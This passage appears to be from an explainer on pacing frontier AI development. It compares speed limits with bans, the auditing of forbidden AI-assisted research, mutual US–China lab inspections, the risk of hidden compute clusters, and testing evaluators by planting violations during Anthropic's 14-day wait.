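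This is manageable within one country because the companies are few and well known, evaluators could read their usage logs, and employees could report violations. Auditors would still have to decide what counts as AI research. For example, an engineer might use the new model to speed up customer service software, and the same code might also speed up reinforcement learning. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to tell the difference, and it would drop the exemptions for safety work if companies abused them.

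Auditors would also have to work fast if the speed limit applied to rival countries. In the example above, a laboratory with 30-day generations that ignored the 90-day wait would build 12 generations in a year, while one that complied would build three to five. American evaluators would need permanent access to Chinese laboratories, and Chinese evaluators to American ones. MIRI's limits on research would require similar access, but its limits on chips and training runs would not. The main part of a ban is therefore easier to verify abroad than a speed limit.

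Pacing makes small secret projects less of a threat to the balance of power between countries. Under a ban, the legal frontier stands still, and a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could eventually pass it if methods kept improving. Pacing lets legal models keep improving, so a cheater would need something like a frontier company's resources to get ahead, and a project that size is much easier to find. But this doesn't help if the hidden model is dangerous even when it is far behind the leaders.

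Negotiators would also have to decide what happens to the chips that pile up during a slowdown, a question that the forum post *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* raises. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance.

Anthropic's 14-day wait could help with that preparation. During each wait, evaluators could use the company's records to try to determine whether anyone had used the new model for forbidden research, and Anthropic could test the evaluators by planting a few violations. If they missed many of these at a cooperative company, a treaty could not rely on the same method at a laboratory that wanted to deceive them.
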